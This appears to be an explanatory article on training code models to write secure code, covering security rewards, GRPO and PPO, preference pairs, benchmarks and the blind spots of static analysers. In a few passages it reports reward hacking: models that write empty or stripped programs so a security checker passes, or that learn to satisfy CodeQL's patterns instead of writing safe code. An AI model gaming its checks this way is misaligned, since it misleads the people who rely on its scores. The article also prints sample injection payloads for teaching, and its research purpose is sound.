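# Training code models with security rewards and secure-code preferences

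## What it means to train a code model on security

A code model is a language model that writes programs. Given a request in plain English or a half-finished file, it produces code one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Much of that code works but is open to attack. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) cites earlier studies that found that 40 percent of the code from GitHub's Copilot and 76 percent of the code from ChatGPT was insecure. The ChatGPT figure comes from 21 security-relevant tasks, 16 of which ChatGPT failed, according to *Code Security Vulnerability Repair Using Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Islam, Karkevandi and Najafirad, 2024), so it is not an estimate for everyday code.

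Researchers try to lower such rates through post-training, which is further training that changes a model's behavior after its initial training on text and code. In 2023, He and Vechev tuned models on collected examples of secure and insecure code. Some researchers have since rewarded models for writing programs that pass a security check. Others have used pairs of programs, one secure and one not, to train models to prefer the secure one.

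### A product search in Python

Suppose a shop needs a function that looks up a product by name in its database. A code model might write this:

```python
def search(conn, term):
    cur = conn.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'")
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Or it might write this:

```python
def search(conn, term):
    cur = conn.cursor()
    cur.execute("SELECT name, price FROM products WHERE name = ?", (term,))
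    return cur.fetchall()
```

The first version pastes whatever the visitor typed into the SQL command (SQL is the language programs use to query databases). This is harmless when the visitor types "kettle", but a visitor can also type `x' UNION SELECT email, password FROM users --`. The apostrophe after the x closes the quotation early, so the database runs the rest as part of the command. If the shop has such a table, the page lists customers' passwords where the products should be. The second version is a parameterised query. The question mark is a placeholder, and the database receives the command and the visitor's text separately, so it treats the text only as a value to search for.

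The fault in the first version is SQL injection, listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). This is a catalogue of types of software weakness kept by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, and work on secure code generation relies heavily on it. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a secure program as one that contains no known exploit pattern from a specified set of CWE categories, so a program whose only faults are outside the set counts as secure.

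Two kinds of automatic check matter here. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer: `search(conn, "kettle")` should return the kettle and its price. Both versions pass. (A test for "chef's knife" would crash the first version, because of the apostrophe, but a test-writer who is thinking about kettles has no particular cause to include it.)

A static analyser looks for weaknesses without running the code. CodeQL and Bandit appear often in this literature. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built their own. To detect SQL injection, it marks the places where outside data enters the program (sources) and the places where that data could do damage (sinks), then traces how data flows from one to the other. In the first version above, a path runs from `term` through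 the assembled string to `cur.execute` with no safeguard on the way, so the analyser reports a vulnerability. In the second, the parameter slot is the safeguard. An analyser can raise false alarms or miss real faults, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Yao and colleagues chose to miss fewer faults and accepted rough rules about what counts as a safeguard.

### What ordinary training leaves out

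Initial training teaches a model to predict the next token of existing code. Training lowers the loss, which adds up the model's errors over all the tokens. Our two functions differ in only one line, so nearly all of the loss comes from text that has no bearing on security. On that line, training pulls the model towards whichever version was more common in similar places, and public repositories contain many insecure versions.

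Islam and colleagues make the same point about models trained to repair code. Their example is a C function that copies data into a buffer and needs one more line, `dest[99] = NULL`, to be safe. A "repair" that omits the line matches the correct answer almost everywhere, so its loss is very low. A model can score well on this measure while returning the vulnerable code nearly unchanged.

Rewarding programs that pass unit tests does not help either, since both versions of the product search pass all the tests. When Yao and colleagues tried it as a comparison for their own method, it made security much worse. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, on database tasks like the product search, with unit tests as the only reward. On 85 held-out tasks, the share of programs that passed all the tests and the share that passed the team's vulnerability detector changed as follows.

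| Model size (parameters) | Working, before | Working, after | Secure, before | Secure, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 41% | 78% | 54% | 5% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 86% | 46% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 65% | 87% | 88% | 6% |

The largest model's count of secure programs fell from 75 out of 85 to 5. The fall was much smaller on a second set of tasks spanning 17 CWEs, where the smallest model went from 36 to 14 percent and the largest from 39 to 35 percent. A reward that doesn't measure security should let a model drift in either direction, so a fall at every size suggests that pasting strings together was the easier way to write a correct query, though the numbers alone can't confirm this. The results do show that a model that writes better code, as measured by unit tests, doesn't necessarily write safer code.

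### Learning from the model's own programs

The remedy is to include security in the score. In reinforcement learning, the code model is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to every possible program. Each program the policy writes during training is a rollout, and its score is its reward. The security reward is the part of the score that depends on the security checker's result, and the functional reward is the part that depends on whether the program does what it is supposed to do.

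Yao and colleagues give a program a security score of 1 if their detector finds no vulnerabilities and 0 otherwise. Its functional score is the share of unit tests it passes. The total reward is a weighted average of the two, except that a program that will not run gets −1. With equal weights, the parameterised search earns 1 and the pasted one earns 0.5. They need the functional score because an empty program has no vulnerabilities, so a model trained on the security score alone can learn to write empty programs, which is a form of reward hacking.

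Training then repeats a loop. The policy receives a prompt and writes one or more programs, and the checkers score them. An update to the model's weights makes the tokens of high-scoring programs more probable and those of low-scoring programs less probable. The updated policy then writes the next batch. This is usually called online training because the programs come from the current model, so they change as it does.

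A program can be "high-scoring" in absolute terms or relative to the model's usual attempts. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of turning unit-test results into training signals, and the absolute score did worst. Most programs for hard problems fail, and an absolute score penalizes every failure, including programs that are better than the model's usual attempt. Subtracting a baseline helped. The baseline was the score of the program the model produces when it takes the most probable token at every step. The difference between a rollout's reward and the expected reward is called its advantage.

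Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that Yao and colleagues use, limits how far one batch can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch for several updates, which needs less data but can badly damage the policy if the updates go too far. They therefore divide the new probability of each choice by its probability when the batch was generated. With their setting of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a change once this ratio rises above 1.2 for a choice with a positive advantage, or falls below 0.8 for one with a negative advantage. If the policy gave the `?` in our secure query a probability of 0.10, and the program did well, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.12 until the policy generates new programs. On seven simulated robotics tasks, this clipping scored 0.82 on a scale where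 the best result is 1, against −0.39 without any limit. PPO usually needs a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, does away with the critic. The policy writes a group of programs for the same prompt, and each one's advantage depends on how it compares with the others:

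$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of program i and G is the number of programs in the group. Take four rollouts for the product search, two parameterised and two pasted, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The update makes the first two programs more probable and the last two less. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on which convention for the standard deviation one uses. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the formula gives about ±0.87.)

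The size of the rewards cancels out when advantages are calculated. Under the equal-weights scheme above, the same four programs would earn 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, but their advantages would still be +1, +1, −1, −1. The weight on security therefore makes a difference only when the programs in a group also differ in how well they work. If all four programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt does not teach the model to prefer one program over another, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out for tasks that are too easy or too hard. This happens when the model always or never writes the parameterised query. A secure program also gets a larger advantage when it is rare in its group. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the one secure program gets an advantage of about 1.73. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among GRPO's biases, since it favours prompts with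 nearly uniform results over those where the model is evenly split.

The basic method also assigns credit coarsely. Every token in a program gets the same advantage, so the function's name and its `return` line get as much credit for a secure query as the `?` placeholder that makes it secure. The irrelevant credit should average out over many rollouts, because the name and the `return` line appear in insecure programs too.

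### Learning from stored pairs

The other way to train on security is offline training, in which the model learns from a fixed set of preference pairs assembled beforehand and writes no programs itself. Each pair has one prompt, one secure program and one insecure program. Our two search functions would make such a pair. Training adjusts the policy so that the secure program becomes more probable relative to the insecure one.

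For *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, GPT-4o wrote nearly 10,000 Python tasks, each with an insecure answer and a secure one. CodeQL and Bandit then analysed the secure answers, and GPT-4o revised them based on the findings. Offline training can therefore also use a security checker, but the checker runs before training begins and its results are stored in the data. This means a slow checker is not much of a problem, whereas in an online loop it may have to check thousands of programs for every update.

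The mistakes in stored pairs of secure and insecure programs may not be the ones the trained model makes. GPT-4o wrote the insecure programs on request, but the models trained on them were much smaller, such as CodeLlama and StarCoder2. An online method trains on the policy's own errors because it samples programs from the policy. However, it can learn from a secure program only if the policy sometimes writes one, while a stored pair already includes one.

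Both approaches differ from three older ones. Imitation of secure examples raises the probability of good programs but gives the model no bad ones to avoid. Constrained decoding steers the model's choice of tokens without changing its weights. Yao and colleagues object that this requires someone to know in advance which vulnerability the task is likely to produce. Repair after generation, which *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) studies, gives a model the finished program along with guidance on its faults. In a test reported in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), models fixed 77 percent of the insecure samples they received.

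### From unit tests to trained reward models

The training method came from work unrelated to security. In 2022 Le and colleagues trained a code model with reinforcement learning, using unit tests to set the reward: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. They added a critic that predicted the outcome, and used its predictions to give different tokens different amounts of credit. They ran tests instead of comparing each program with a reference solution because textual similarity is a poor measure of whether code is correct.

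Islam and colleagues brought reinforcement learning to vulnerability repair in January 2024. They used PPO to train CodeGen2, an open code model, to fix faulty C and C++ functions. The reward was the sum of two similarity scores. CodeBLEU compares the new lines with a reference fix by their tokens, syntax and data flow, and BERTScore compares texts by how close their tokens are in meaning. Neither score measured whether the vulnerability was gone. The largest model's match with the reference repairs, on a 0-to-1 scale of overlapping word sequences, rose from 0.80 after imitation training alone to 0.86 after reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that such measures do not capture security.

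In one of the paper's examples, the models were given a function that copies an internet address. The imitation-trained model returned the function unchanged, while the reinforcement-trained model added a line. The paper presents this as a fix for a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. But the new line only checks that the two pointers differ and that the source is not null, and doesn't compare any sizes.

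Researchers used similarity partly out of necessity. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, observes that vulnerability repair often lacks a reliable signal from running the code, unlike ordinary bug-fixing, where tests can show whether a patch works. Later work largely looked for better ways to evaluate the code.

Preference pairs appeared in late 2024, when Xu and colleagues applied direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from pairs, to vulnerable programs and their fixed versions. In May 2025, Yao and colleagues added a static analyser to the online training loop, so the security reward no longer needed a reference answer. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) likewise combined a reward for functional correctness with one from static analysis, and gave partial credit to programs that at least ran or printed something. Its small evaluation provides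 little evidence about security, because the static analyser Bandit flagged nothing.

In February 2026 Wu and colleagues replaced the analyser with a vulnerability reward model, an 8-billion-parameter language model they had trained to judge whether code is vulnerable. Their reasons were that analysers cover a fixed list of weaknesses and languages, that the better ones are slow, and that many need code that compiles, while training tasks often ask for a single function with no surrounding code. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), from the same month, also uses a language model for the reward, in this case a teacher model that works from a written prompt.

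## Deciding how success will be measured

A team that trains a code model on security should choose its test before it starts, because common tests can lead to different conclusions about whether the same method helped. Programs generated with SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) passed a security check 71.91 percent of the time. *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure fell to 29.14 percent when Fu and colleagues counted only the programs that also passed their unit tests.

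A training method can appear to help or harm depending on the measure, so anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results can report whichever one looks best. When Wu and colleagues tested SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method from 2024, on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it raised the security rate on one benchmark from 62 to 68 percent but lowered a score that counts security and function together from 32 to 24 percent. On a second benchmark, the security rate fell from 34 to 19 percent.

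For years researchers measured security on one dataset and functional correctness on another. Most security datasets had no unit tests, and the usual functional dataset, HumanEval, consists of small algorithmic exercises that give a model little chance to write insecure code. A model could therefore score well on both by solving the HumanEval exercises and returning empty functions on the security tasks.

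### Three scores for the same programs

The security rate is the share of programs in which the security checker finds no vulnerability. The functional rate is the average functional score, usually the share of unit tests that each program passes. A joint score credits a program only to the extent that it is both secure and working. Wu and colleagues use the Effective Safety Rate (ESR):

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \cdot s_i$$

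Here N is the number of tasks, f_i is the functional score (from 0 to 1) of the program for task i, and s_i is 1 if that program is secure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for ten tasks, once before security training and once after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, passes all tests | 4 | 3 |
| Secure, passes half the tests | 1 | 1 |
| Secure, but an empty function | 0 | 4 |
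| Insecure, passes all tests | 5 | 2 |
| **Security rate** | 50% | 80% |
| **Functional rate** | 95% | 55% |
| **ESR** | 45% | 35% |

Training has replaced three insecure programs and one good one with empty functions, so the security rate rises by 30 points and ESR falls by 10. Multiplying the two separate rates gives 0.44 (0.80 × 0.55), well above the correct ESR of 0.35, because the broken programs are mostly the "secure" ones. Measuring ESR therefore requires running both checks on the same programs.

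Secure-pass@1, the measure Fu and colleagues used on SVEN, is stricter. It counts a program only if the program passes every unit test and the checker finds nothing. Our model's score falls from 40 to 30 percent on this measure. Another measure, the functionality-security gap, is the share of programs that work minus the share that work and are secure. It is useful for comparing ordinary models but can mislead when training damages a model. In our example, the gap narrows from 50 points to 20, which looks like progress, but it narrows only because fewer programs work.

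A joint score such as an ESR of 35 percent doesn't show whether the remaining programs are insecure or broken, so readers also need the separate rates for security and correctness.

### What the main benchmarks check

| Benchmark | Tasks | Check for security | Check for function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | Its own pattern-based analyser | None |
| SecurityEval | 130 | CodeQL | None |
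| SecCodePLT | Over 1,000 | Tests, in 44 risk categories | Tests, but missing for many tasks |
| CWEval | 119 | Attack inputs | Unit tests |
| BaxBench | 392 | Exploits against a running server | Functional tests |

CyberSecEval uses vulnerable code mined automatically from open-source repositories. The model gets either the lines before the vulnerable part or a language model's summary of the function. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's analyser flagged only 562 of the benchmark's own 1,916 vulnerable samples, because many snippets had syntax errors or missing dependencies. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with hand labels in which the analyser found 79 percent of the real faults. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so Wu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash score each program's functionality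 from 0 to 5. An ESR on CyberSecEval therefore depends on a language model's judgement instead of the tests that CWEval uses.

SecurityEval relies on CodeQL, which can miss many weaknesses. In code from GitHub's Copilot, SecurityEval reports that CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46 percent of samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.84 percent. Most of the task descriptions are one sentence long and don't specify a program's behaviour precisely enough to test. Some examples come from MITRE's public CWE pages, so they may have been in a model's initial training data.

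SecCodePLT separates programs that fail, those that work but are insecure, and those that work and are secure. This is the right division, but nearly half of SecCodePLT's samples lack test cases.

In CWEval, Peng and colleagues gave every task a secure reference solution and an insecure one that works equally well on ordinary inputs. One task is to redirect a visitor to a requested address only if it belongs to a given domain. If `host` is the requested site and `domain` is `example.com`, the two solutions differ in one condition:

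```python
host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain)    # secure
host.endswith(domain)                            # insecure
```

Both the secure and insecure conditions accept `music.example.com`, which the functional test checks. The insecure condition also accepts `attack-example.com`, a domain anyone could register, and the security test tries it. Other tests measure running time, to catch programs an attacker could stall, or check for illegal memory access. The task descriptions never mention security, because a user who doesn't think about security won't ask for it.

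The redirect task also suggests why SafeCoder's security rate could rise on CyberSecEval and fall on CWEval, since two benchmarks can count different behaviour as secure. A static analyser passes an empty function, but CWEval's security test fails it because the test expects the program to send the visitor to `https://example.com`.

CWEval is small, and its tasks are single functions. BaxBench is closer to real software. The model writes a complete web backend, the part of an application that runs on the server, and the testers attack it. Exploits succeed against around half of the backends that work correctly. A successful exploit proves that a fault is real, which a pattern match can't do, but a program can withstand every attack the testers wrote and still have a hole they didn't think of.

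Most of these tasks also start from scratch, whereas programmers usually extend existing code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested coding agents (models that edit files and run commands by themselves) on code bases that were either secure or insecure. Compared with starting from scratch, the agents produced a smaller share of secure, working backends when the existing code was insecure, and a larger share when it was secure. In C and C++ tasks, every agent, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse in an insecure code base than in a secure one.

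### How strong models score in 2026

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families on CWEval, sampling 100 programs per task from each model for a total of 380,800. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest. No family closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap was as wide as the one an earlier study had found for Llama, the only family in that study whose weights are public. Most models still wrote code vulnerable to log injection (CWE-117), in which an attacker forges log entries by inserting line breaks. The newest proprietary models also made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided, so a family's average can improve while its code gets worse in particular ways.

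The gap between function and security is larger for agents working in real repositories. Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from such repositories. In April 2026, the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent for function and 24.0 percent for security on the leaderboard in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Endor Labs is a security vendor, but its result is consistent with the others.

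Many of the proposed fixes were tested on models from 2023 and 2024. Their gains may not carry over to models that already produce working code much more often and make different mistakes.

### Dai and colleagues' re-evaluation

The most detailed re-test of earlier methods is that of Dai, Xu and Tao, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, which the ICSE software engineering conference accepted for 2026. It first appeared as *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025). It covers four methods:

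- SVEN learns a short prefix that steers an otherwise unchanged model towards secure code.
- SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure and insecure programs.
- CodeGuard+ adds security hints to the prompt and constrains the choice of tokens as the model writes.
- PromSec scans the output with Bandit, repairs it with a second network, and has the model turn the repaired code into a better prompt.

None of the four uses a security reward in reinforcement learning or trains on preference pairs, so the sizes of the losses can't be assumed to hold for those methods. Wu and colleagues did, however, measure a fall in ESR for ProSec, Xu and colleagues' preference-pair method.

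Dai and colleagues applied the methods to five open models: CodeLlama-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral-7B and StarCoder-1B. They could test only PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, because the other methods need access to a model's internals. The tasks came from SecCodePLT and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 Python problems with unit tests. For SecCodePLT, they had a language model write test inputs and used the reference solutions' outputs as the correct answers. They counted a program as secure only if three static analysers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit, all found no problems.

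They report secure-pass@1 and a gentler joint score of their own, SAFE. A secure program that passes a share p of its tests earns

$$\frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1}$$

and an insecure one earns nothing. Passing half the tests is worth about 0.38, less than the 0.5 it would add to ESR, so SAFE favours programs that are nearly finished.

SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered both joint scores on BigCodeBench. PromSec cut them by more than half for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. CodeGuard+ raised them for CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered them for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. It had an advantage, though, because the researchers chose its hints based on the weaknesses that the analysers had already found in the unmodified model's code. The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model originally used to evaluate PromSec, show how readers would miss the loss if they looked only at the separate scores.

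| GPT-3.5-Turbo on BigCodeBench | Alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 99% | 99% |
| Secure according to Bearer | 64% | 73% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 75% | 85% |
| Passes all unit tests | 51% | 32% |
| Secure-pass@1 | 32% | 24% |
| SAFE | 44% | 38% |

(The paper's text gives the fall in SAFE as 28 percent. Its own figures, 0.4445 and 0.3810, make it 14 percent.)

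On the SecCodePLT tasks, almost no method improved the joint scores. That result is weaker evidence, because joint scores can hardly change when nearly every program fails, and even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.74 percent of tasks. The researchers attribute the failures to the difficulty of the tasks, but the tests' expected outputs were copied from a single reference solution, so the tests may also reject programs that are correct in another way.

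To find out how programs lost their functionality, Dai and colleagues looked at BigCodeBench programs that had worked before a method was applied. Of DeepSeek-Coder's working but insecure programs, SVEN made 47 percent secure but broken, and PromSec did the same to 43 percent. When they read these programs, they found that the risky lines were simply missing in 75 percent of SVEN's cases and 92 percent of PromSec's. In one example, the task was to create a set of files containing random numbers. The original program did so but let a caller write outside the intended folder. With CodeGuard+, the model returned only the imports and the function's first line.

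A smaller group, 9 percent of SVEN's cases and 6 percent of CodeGuard+'s, was what the paper calls "garbage code", such as the word "task" repeated over and over. Some other programs ran but were unrelated to the request.

The methods also damaged code that needed no repair. Averaged over all the models and methods, 42 percent of the BigCodeBench programs that had been working and secure stopped working, and about 4 percent of secure programs became insecure. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder had copied a spreadsheet safely with a Python library, but with CodeGuard+ it built a shell command from the file names, which an attacker could use to run their own commands.

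### The vulnerabilities CodeQL missed

In Dai and colleagues' study, CodeQL rated nearly 100 percent of the programs secure for every model, with or without a security method, so it couldn't show whether a method improved security. Bearer and Bandit gave scores about 25 points lower for most models on BigCodeBench, and sometimes one showed an improvement where the other didn't.

The researchers then sampled 44 programs that Mistral had written with SVEN and inspected them by hand. Their table lists 42 of these, half of which were vulnerable.

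| Checker | Vulnerable programs caught, out of 21 | Safe programs wrongly flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21. The two language models caught nearly all of them, but only because they flagged nearly everything, and Llama's verdicts carry no information. The sample is small and comes from one model and one method, so it doesn't establish a general miss rate.

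Labelling by hand has its own difficulties. The paper's leading example of a missed vulnerability is a program that runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task was to run the script the user provides, so any working answer would have the same "fault". Tessa and colleagues' position paper has a clearer case. SVEN wrote a function that takes a login token from a request and unpacks it with Python's `pickle`, which lets an attacker run arbitrary code. Bandit flagged it and CodeQL did not. The paper's explanation is that CodeQL stopped tracking the data inside an error-handling block, but CodeQL may never have treated the data as coming from outside, since the function receives it as an ordinary argument.

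Peng and colleagues found that small changes in how code is written can determine whether CodeQL flags a vulnerability. CodeQL's rule for redirects flags the condition `".example.com" in host`, which wrongly accepts `a.example.com.attack.com`. If the program stores `"example.com"` in a variable and tests `DOMAIN in host`, the same attack works but CodeQL doesn't flag it. They also present a correct CodeQL warning as a false alarm. The flagged program checks whether the last two parts of the host name end in `example.com`, but `attack-example.com` has only two parts and passes that check, so the program is vulnerable.

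The largest claim about how far static analysers overestimate security comes from Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026). They re-tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks with tests for both function and security. For each task, the secure reference solution must pass every test and the insecure one must fail at least one security test (*Toward Secure Code Generation*, 2024). With ordinary prompts, CodeQL rated 65 to 98 percent of the outputs secure, while the tests found only 3 to 13 percent both secure and working. The 2026 paper, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, concludes that static analysers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. However, much of that difference comes from broken code, because 37 to 60 percent of the outputs didn't run, and CodeQL isn't meant to detect that. The paper also reports a stricter score that requires every checker and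 the tests to agree, but this score is higher than the one from the tests alone, which is impossible if all the conditions apply to the same programs. The broad pattern agrees with Dai and colleagues' results, but the exact multiples are doubtful.

### When training and testing share a checker

These misses matter more when the checker also supplies the training signal. Suppose a team rewards a model based on CodeQL's output for the redirect task. A program that compares host names properly gets the full security reward, but so does one that moves `"example.com"` into a variable and is still vulnerable. Training makes both more probable. If the team then evaluates the model with CodeQL, the model gets a perfect score whichever program it has learned to write.

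The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. HexaCoder, a fine-tuning method from 2024, uses CodeQL to guide how it creates secure training examples. Tessa and colleagues warn in a position paper that models trained this way may learn to satisfy CodeQL's patterns without learning the principle behind them, but they offer no experiment showing that this happened.

Kadam's re-test provides some evidence that the concern is justified. Security methods far more often reduced the number of faults that detectors found than raised the share of programs that were both secure and working. More generally, when he compared methods for improving code at an equal number of model calls, training-based methods beat a simple baseline only on the counts produced by their own analysers. In this baseline, called best-of-n, the unmodified model writes several programs and a ranking program selects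 one. The comparison is demanding for a trained model, which is trained once and then needs only one attempt per task. Still, a team that skips it can't tell how much of its gain it could have had by sampling a few more programs.

The remedy is to grade the model with a checker that wasn't used in training, preferably one of a different kind. A second static analyser helps, but it also examines the program's text and may miss some of the same vulnerabilities. A test that runs an attack checks how the program behaves, however the code is worded. The training checker's score is still worth reporting, because if it rises while the attack test results stay the same, the model has probably learned to satisfy the checker rather than to write more secure code. But attack tests are scarce because people have to write and verify them, which is why CWEval has only 119 tasks, far fewer than a training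 run needs.

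## Choosing tasks that lead the model to write insecure code

A training run needs thousands of tasks, and most ready-made coding tasks give a model little chance to write insecure code. A sorting exercise, for example, can't lead to cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where a program puts a visitor's text into a web page unfiltered and lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. *ProSec* (Xu, Su et al., 2024) found that only about 0.7 percent of a standard set of coding instructions could trigger a weakness from the CWE list.

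### Why a group needs both verdicts

GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If the security checker passes every program in a group, or fails every one, the security reward is the same for each, so it cancels out and teaches the policy nothing about security. The policy may still learn to write working code from that group. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts whose rollouts all earn the same reward "zero-variance prompts".

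Suppose every rollout has the same chance p of being insecure. A group of eight then contains both verdicts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8$$

| Chance that a rollout is insecure | Groups with both verdicts |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% |
| 17.5% (25 times as high) | 78.5% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 99.3% | 5.5% |

With ordinary instructions, about one group in 18 provides information about security. Xu and colleagues report that their tasks triggered 25 times as much vulnerable code. At that rate, nearly four groups in five would provide it.

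Using 0.7 percent as the chance for each rollout is a simplification, because the figure is a share of a dataset and the risk varies a great deal from task to task. This variation lowers the share of mixed groups. If 1.4 percent of prompts produce insecure code half the time and the rest never do, the average is still 0.7 percent, but only 1.4 percent of groups are mixed. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits for each average rate.

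The last row shows that a task can also be too hard. The best task for GRPO is one that the model gets wrong about half the time. Offline training can use harder tasks. Xu and colleagues can use a task that the model always fails, because they get the secure half of a pair by having the model repair its insecure program.

Unanimous groups also shrink the gradient from the rest of the batch. As *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains, the loss is averaged over all the rollouts, so if half of them have zero advantage, the gradient is half as large. Trainers can compensate by running more prompts, as Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) do in *PurpCode* when few prompts in the previous batch were informative. They can also vary the number of rollouts per prompt, which is the subject of *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026). Both remedies take a lot of compute when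 insecure programs are this rare. At a rate of 0.7 percent, even 64 rollouts would include an insecure program only 36 percent of the time.

The few mixed groups that ordinary prompts produce are also fragile, because nearly all of them contain only one insecure program. That program gets an advantage of −2.65, while the seven secure ones get +0.38 each. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes this weight on a single differing program as disproportionate, and here it depends on one verdict that may be wrong. If the checker wrongly flags 1 percent of secure programs, ordinary prompts produce more false alarms than real findings. At the same error rate, the more provocative tasks produce about one false alarm for every 21 real findings.

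### Starting from the weakness

Real vulnerabilities are hard to collect in bulk. Xu and colleagues point out that SafeCoder's data collection yielded only 465 examples from 145 million commits (saved changes to a project's code). Their method, ProSec, instead generates tasks from the CWE catalogue. The explanation below uses SQL injection as an example.

1. Choose a language and a CWE, such as Python and CWE-89.
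2. Ask a general-purpose language model, in this case Claude 3.5 Haiku, which programming scenarios tend to trigger that weakness in that language. One answer might be a page that searches a database for whatever a visitor typed.
3. Take an ordinary instruction for the same language from an existing dataset, such as "filter a list of products by name".
4. Have the model merge the two into a new task, such as a function that finds products in a database from a visitor's search term.
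5. Repeat this with many ordinary instructions, sampling several answers each time at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more varied.
6. Sort the results into clusters of similar tasks and keep only the one at the centre of each.

Xu and colleagues added the last two steps because the tasks in early trials were too alike. For each CWE, they generated 10,000 instructions and kept 2,000, at a cost of about five dollars. They showed that the remaining tasks are less alike, but did not measure how this affects the security of a model trained with them.

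The merging prompt requires a natural-sounding task that takes at most 100 lines of code. The task can't name the weakness or tell the developer to write unsafe code. Before answering, the model has to check that its draft sounds natural and doesn't directly ask for vulnerable code.

A task can invite a weakness and still leave the model an easy way around it. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to list the files in a directory. An insecure program pastes the user's directory name into a shell command, so a user who types `dir; rm -rf $HOME` deletes the home directory. But the model may also write a program that runs a fixed example command. The checker rightly finds no injection, yet the program shows nothing about handling a user's input safely. (The paper's suggested fix is to pass a list to `os.system`, which accepts only a string. Python's `subprocess.run` is the function that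 takes a list.)

This is why Xu and colleagues build their secure examples by repairing insecure ones. GRPO has no such safeguard, so the hard-coded command would earn the full security reward. A mixed group is only useful if its programs differ in how they handle the danger, so the task should make the danger unavoidable. Here, the task could specify that the user types in the directory's name.

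### Starting from vulnerable code

SecCoderX, the method of Wu and colleagues, starts with functions from real projects as they stood before a security fix. The functions come from PrimeVul and R2Vul, two datasets for training vulnerability detectors. The datasets don't include a request that would lead a model to write such a function, so Wu and colleagues reconstruct one.

First, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a vulnerable snippet and describes applications in which a developer might have written something similar. It writes ten descriptions per snippet for CWEs with fewer than 1,000 examples and five for the others. Wu and colleagues call these descriptions, each only a few sentences long, plausible repositories. They then take up to 1,000 descriptions for each CWE and randomly assign each one C, C++, Java, JavaScript or Python.

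A language model then writes a task that fits the description and is likely to lead to code with the weakness. If the description doesn't fit the language, the model makes up another description. If the weakness can't occur in that language, the model picks a different language, so buffer overflows assigned to Python should mostly end up in C or C++. This produces about 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs and five languages. Each CWE has at most 1,000 tasks and the average is about the same, so rare weaknesses get about as many tasks as common ones.

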